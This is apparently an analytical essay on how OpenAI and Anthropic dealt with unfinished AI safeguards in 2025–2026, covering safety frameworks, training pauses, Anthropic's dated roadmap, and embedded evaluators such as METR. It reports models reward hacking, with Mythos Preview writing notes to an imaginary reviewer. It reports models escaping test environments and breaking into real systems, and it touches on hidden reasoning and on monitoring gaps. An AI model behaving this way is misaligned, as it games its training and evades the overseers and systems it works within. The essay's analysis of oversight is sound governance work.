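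OpenAI announced further measures on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company trains its models in environments with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Research systems cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

### The first Critical model

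On 7 August, while OpenAI was still investigating the breach, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The 2025 framework prescribed a halt in this situation. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

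OpenAI responded with a substantial but partial halt. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Much of the other work on Astra had to stop until it met stricter security requirements, while work that already met them continued. That may be consistent with the framework if the new requirements count as the standard OpenAI had promised to specify. Outsiders could not check this in August because OpenAI had not yet written the requirements into the framework.

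The pause still put safety work ahead of research, which a deadline in a backlog seldom does. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work and accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. It is unclear how much of this the framework caused, since the breach alone might have made OpenAI stop.

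OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and said OpenAI had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI had also required stronger safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model itself before the launch. Wanting to release a valuable product gave OpenAI a reason to finish the safeguards, much as the email team would hurry to build its gate if it could not switch on sending without one.

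Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. That would move the check from launch to the stage when the July agents got out. OpenAI described a full "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term aim, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

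### Three dismissals and four outside assessors

OpenAI has also moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for the move. A central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, and analysts who sit beside the engineers may get quicker results. But those analysts may also find it harder to hold up a product their own manager wants to ship, which is why Microsoft takes its security advisors from outside the team. The events of May suggest that OpenAI did not lack closeness between analysts and engineers, since an internal team saw the problem early but the leaders who needed to understand it did not.

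On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

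The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share with outsiders, particularly about models that can carry out cyberattacks. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI will learn less from its evaluators if employees fear they could be fired for speaking frankly with them.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The scope will matter a great deal, because METR had good access in August but was not asked to examine the weeks in which OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. An assessor free to examine unfinished safeguards could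 ask which tests still run without monitors, who agreed to that, and when it will end.

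## Anthropic's dated list of unfinished safeguards

Anthropic already publishes some of the information an outside assessor would want from OpenAI. Since February 2026, it has kept a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists unfinished safety work with a target date for each goal and a log of changes. The target dates make it easier for outsiders to tell when Anthropic is late than it was with Microsoft's 28 security actions, which had no completion dates when Microsoft announced them in 2024. But Anthropic introduced the roadmap in the same revision that removed a stricter promise to hold back its models until the necessary safeguards were ready.

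### Safeguards before the next level

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how much harm they could do, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised that whenever its safeguards fell behind, it would stop scaling (training ever more capable models) or delay releases until they caught up. Because of this promise, nobody had to decide as a launch date approached whether a missing safeguard justified a delay.

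The rule had its main test in May 2025. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy's revision history (Anthropic, 2026) includes the plans for ASL-3 that Anthropic published in October 2024 and described as non-binding. Classifiers would check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring would look for threats the classifiers had missed, and staff would fix the classifiers whenever someone found a way past them. Anthropic would also vet any partner that needed weaker protections and add barriers against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

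Seven months later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It applied them as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's own policy barred it from releasing an ASL-3 model without the protections, so it could not ship first and finish the safeguard later, as Boeing could in 2017. Anthropic credits the policy with getting the ASL-3 work done. Nobody can know what the company would have built without the rule, but the safeguards were in place when the product shipped.

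### Two changes to the rule

Anthropic could rewrite the policy it had to follow. The first version required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months.

Anthropic explained that the extra days had improved its elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Rushed testers may not try hard enough and so wrongly conclude that a model is harmless. This is a good reason to allow a late test, but a weaker reason to double the interval.

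The same review found that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and counting its best attempt. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk. It deserves credit for reporting them, unlike Boeing, which did not report its broken alert. Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better.

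The second change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch of Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. Few companies could stop a determined expert who already has access, but Anthropic relaxed its standard just before first having to meet it, which Microsoft's rule on bug bars forbids. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the launch prompted the change.

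When Anthropic published the 2023 policy, it had not yet worked out the safeguards for ASL-4, but it promised to define that level by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, the policy still left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a later update. OpenAI's framework had the same gap when the company found it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra.

### From a gate to a list of goals

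On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer commits the company to hold back on its own whenever its safeguards are behind. The new policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by the roadmap and by Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the danger from all the models it has deployed. In April, after readers asked for clarifications, Anthropic revised the policy to state that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. Any company is free to do so, but in the 2023 policy Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were behind.

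The old rule was hard to apply partly because Anthropic had to know which level a model had reached. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". So it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

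Competition was another difficulty, because if Anthropic stopped and its rivals continued, customers might move to models with weaker safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made a related argument nine months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

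On the roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) argues that public goals work as a "forcing function". Many of the goals require people in different departments, with different managers, to prioritize the same work. A published date gives them a shared reason to do so. The embarrassment of publicly missing a known date might be the kind of small, prompt penalty that works in the procrastination model.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company. GovAI also points out that much now depends on the list, because Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant roadmap goals if a model reaches the threshold for automating research and development. This is a looser obligation than having the safeguard in place before going further, since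 a company can pursue a goal for years without reaching it.

Critics say such goals are not really commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects the roadmap to influence Anthropic somewhat, but sees nothing in it that binds the company in any important way. Anthropic can change the roadmap at any time, so readers have to trust the company. Anthropic partly concedes the point, saying only that it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal because the company could not meet it.

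Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, but every full-time employee gets the complete version, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to hold the company to its mission. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Employees who think the company has broken the policy can report it through channels that Anthropic expanded in early 2026, and rules against retaliation protect them.

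### How the goals turned out

The log records even the correction of a mistyped date. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of finished and altered goals, preserves the earlier wording and dates. US agencies must likewise leave the original date visible when they extend a repair. Together the two pages give this record:

| Goal | First date | Later change | Position on 19 October 2026 |
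|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic set no follow-up goal | Finished on 29 March |
| First phase of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without the physical security |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Anthropic counted it as met on 8 July |
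| Prototype that shows which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed | Working prototype |
| Checks that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated search for ways past the filters | 1 January 2027 | None | Finished on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
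| Wide improvement of internal security | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added | Open |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New in October | Open |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New in October | Open |

Anthropic had closed seven goals by October. It finished five by their original target dates or within about a week of them, finished one four and a half months late, and retired one with part of the work undone. That is a far better record than most backlogs have. However, the two April goals only required Anthropic to begin projects and write a report, which did not produce safeguards by themselves, and it had said beforehand that it was highly confident of meeting both.

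The policy proposals probably met their target date too, because the Advanced AI Framework, which contains them, is dated June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The log entry came a week after the target.

The data report shows how work can be taken off a public list before it is finished. Anthropic promises some customers that it will not retain their data, which makes misuse harder to detect afterwards. After completing the report, Anthropic had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it would not set one. On 5 May, it announced that it would not. It was starting a major project to change its practices for certain future models, and thought that "other internal processes" would keep the work going. They may, but the roadmap was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. Outsiders now have no date by which to expect the new practices.

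On the same day, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the secure research environment. This was a small-scale trial of how its researchers might work under extreme security, on networks cut off from outside networks. Anthropic said it had moved people to the wider security improvements due in July 2027, which it expected to do more good. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two.

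Moving the date was a reasonable choice between two safeguards, and Anthropic said what it was gaining in return. By October, it had built prototype environments, listed the controls it would need and begun introducing some of them. But it had put other work ahead of the physical security in the original plan. It then added the physical security of data centres to the list due in July 2027, which may cover some of what it left out.

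The October goal for Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, is harder to assess. Anthropic kept the public document up to date and tested new models against it. It also tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It tried out a system to check a sample of training data for conflicts with the constitution, but sensibly stopped running it routinely because the system found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic had agreed that more testing on misaligned models was needed, but it retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, without setting a new date for that testing.

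In July, Anthropic had also reworded a deadline within this goal. It had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic rewrote the document on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 July, the old deadline would be 30 May and the new one 29 September. Anthropic called this a clarification. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a draft that shapes no deployed model matters little to the public, but it does give Anthropic more time to publish.

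Anthropic's best result was an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The company had been paying outsiders to find weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers. It tested the system on the same eight questions against three generations of those classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contest took weeks or months. Anthropic met this goal almost three months early, though it judged the result itself and had not yet published a detailed account.

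The remaining security work is the most demanding. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal is not due until July 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the improvements listed under that goal. If its forecast is right, AI could have this capability several months before the security improvements are finished. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to delay the models until the security was in place.

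The list of open goals also has no dated goal for alignment, one of the roadmap's four main areas. The only remaining commitment in that area is the promise to keep the public constitution current.

### A month to repair the training tasks

Some of the most serious catch-up work of 2026 was not on the roadmap. Anthropic trains its models partly in "environments", which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If a task has a loophole, a model may learn to get the score without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty.

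By spring, staff were producing environments faster than Anthropic could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automatic checks flagged, and flaws were appearing faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

Having the reviewers work harder would not have solved this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 100 environments a week and its reviewers can check 80. The backlog grows by 20 a week. If production stops for four weeks, the same reviewers can clear 320, which is sixteen weeks of growth. The backlog will start growing again when production resumes unless the company also changes how it makes or checks the environments.

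In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. New rules specified how environments and rewards must work, and the teams that had built the environments used the time to test and fix them. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks. Each of these had to be repaired and given a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

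Anthropic began a wider security effort in early April. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Among other changes, the company cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

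Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work. Unlike a freeze under Google's sample policy, this one should not end just because time has passed, and a team that wants to build features again has a reason to finish quickly. Anthropic says most teams had met their criteria by early summer, but it did not publish the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they were.

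Anthropic later tested what could happen without such quality control. It trained a model on 80 real environments that had been exploited in training or looked exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can do harm, but weaker evidence of how much harm the freeze prevented, because Anthropic's normal mix contained far fewer bad tasks.

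Under the new review process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A second person could also check a sample of the dismissals, much as the email team could test its reviewers with deliberately faulty drafts.

The security effort also missed the company's evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during such tests. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had mostly relied on software to review a sample of the records afterwards. Finishing the roadmap early would probably not have closed this gap, because its monitoring goal covers AI development inside the company.

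Anthropic then paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It resumed them with practices that testers must follow when a model's safeguards are reduced. For example, testers should verify before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and a monitor should end any run that exceeds its permitted scope. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some were still awaiting human review or a better classifier. Anthropic's October report on real websites showed that these controls did not prevent further problems.

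Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The spring freeze fits the ad hoc description fairly well, since the public learned the details only in August.

### METR's staff inside the company

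Since October 2026, outsiders have had a better chance of checking such claims. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate OpenAI's July breach, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

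An embedded evaluator's right to publish matters as much as their access, because it lets an evaluator who finds that a safeguard is late tell people who have no stake in the launch. OpenAI, by contrast, can ask its assessors to wait before publishing.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the comparison with banking when Amodei proposed it in September. Karpf argues that bank examiners are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. METR has no such power. If it reported that Anthropic had missed a deadline, the company would be embarrassed, which is also the only penalty for not following the roadmap.

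METR's presence could still make that penalty more likely. Anthropic currently decides for itself whether it has "broadly achieved" a goal. If METR's work extends to the roadmap, its staff could check Anthropic's claims against the original plan and publish what they find. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support this kind of access, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

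### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay that news organisations described differently. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay to training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week pause in a model's release.

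Amodei's essay describes three separate decisions, and the six weeks apply only to training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on training, and Johnson quotes the sentences on release and internal use.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on the security of the weights and on alignment |
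| General release of new frontier models | Until the condition is met | Better misuse classifiers |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | While the work continued | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Delaying it affects a model that does not exist yet, while the pause in releases affects models Anthropic had already built and pushed back some launches. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that customers can still use the current models.

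Anthropic delayed training because it had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks "very substantial" when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and other safety projects, so the delay should achieve more than waiting alone would.

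Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. That makes January a review date, when the default should be to keep waiting, but Anthropic will judge its own progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, before the decision, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The higher standard is therefore newer than both the policy and the October roadmap.

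One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. METR's embedded staff may also be able to tell whether a training run has started, but a run delayed by the pause would look much the same to them as one Anthropic had always planned to start in January.

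Anthropic is trying one rule that outsiders could check more easily. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. As with Railway's 48-hour delay, the work presumably goes ahead if nobody objects.

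Amodei also wants Congress to consider stronger limits for every developer. One option is to restrict the computing power companies may use for AI research. The other, which Amodei prefers, is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by Ortutay. This is close to the rule Anthropic adopted for itself in 2023 and gave up in February 2026. A law would remove the main objection to that rule, because domestic competitors would have to wait too. It would also prevent Anthropic from rewriting the condition just before a launch.

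Until there is such a law, Anthropic could make its January condition firmer by using dates it has already published. Its goals for monitoring AI development inside the company and for automatically investigating attacks are both due on 1 January. Anthropic could refuse to begin pretraining until METR confirms that the company has met both goals.
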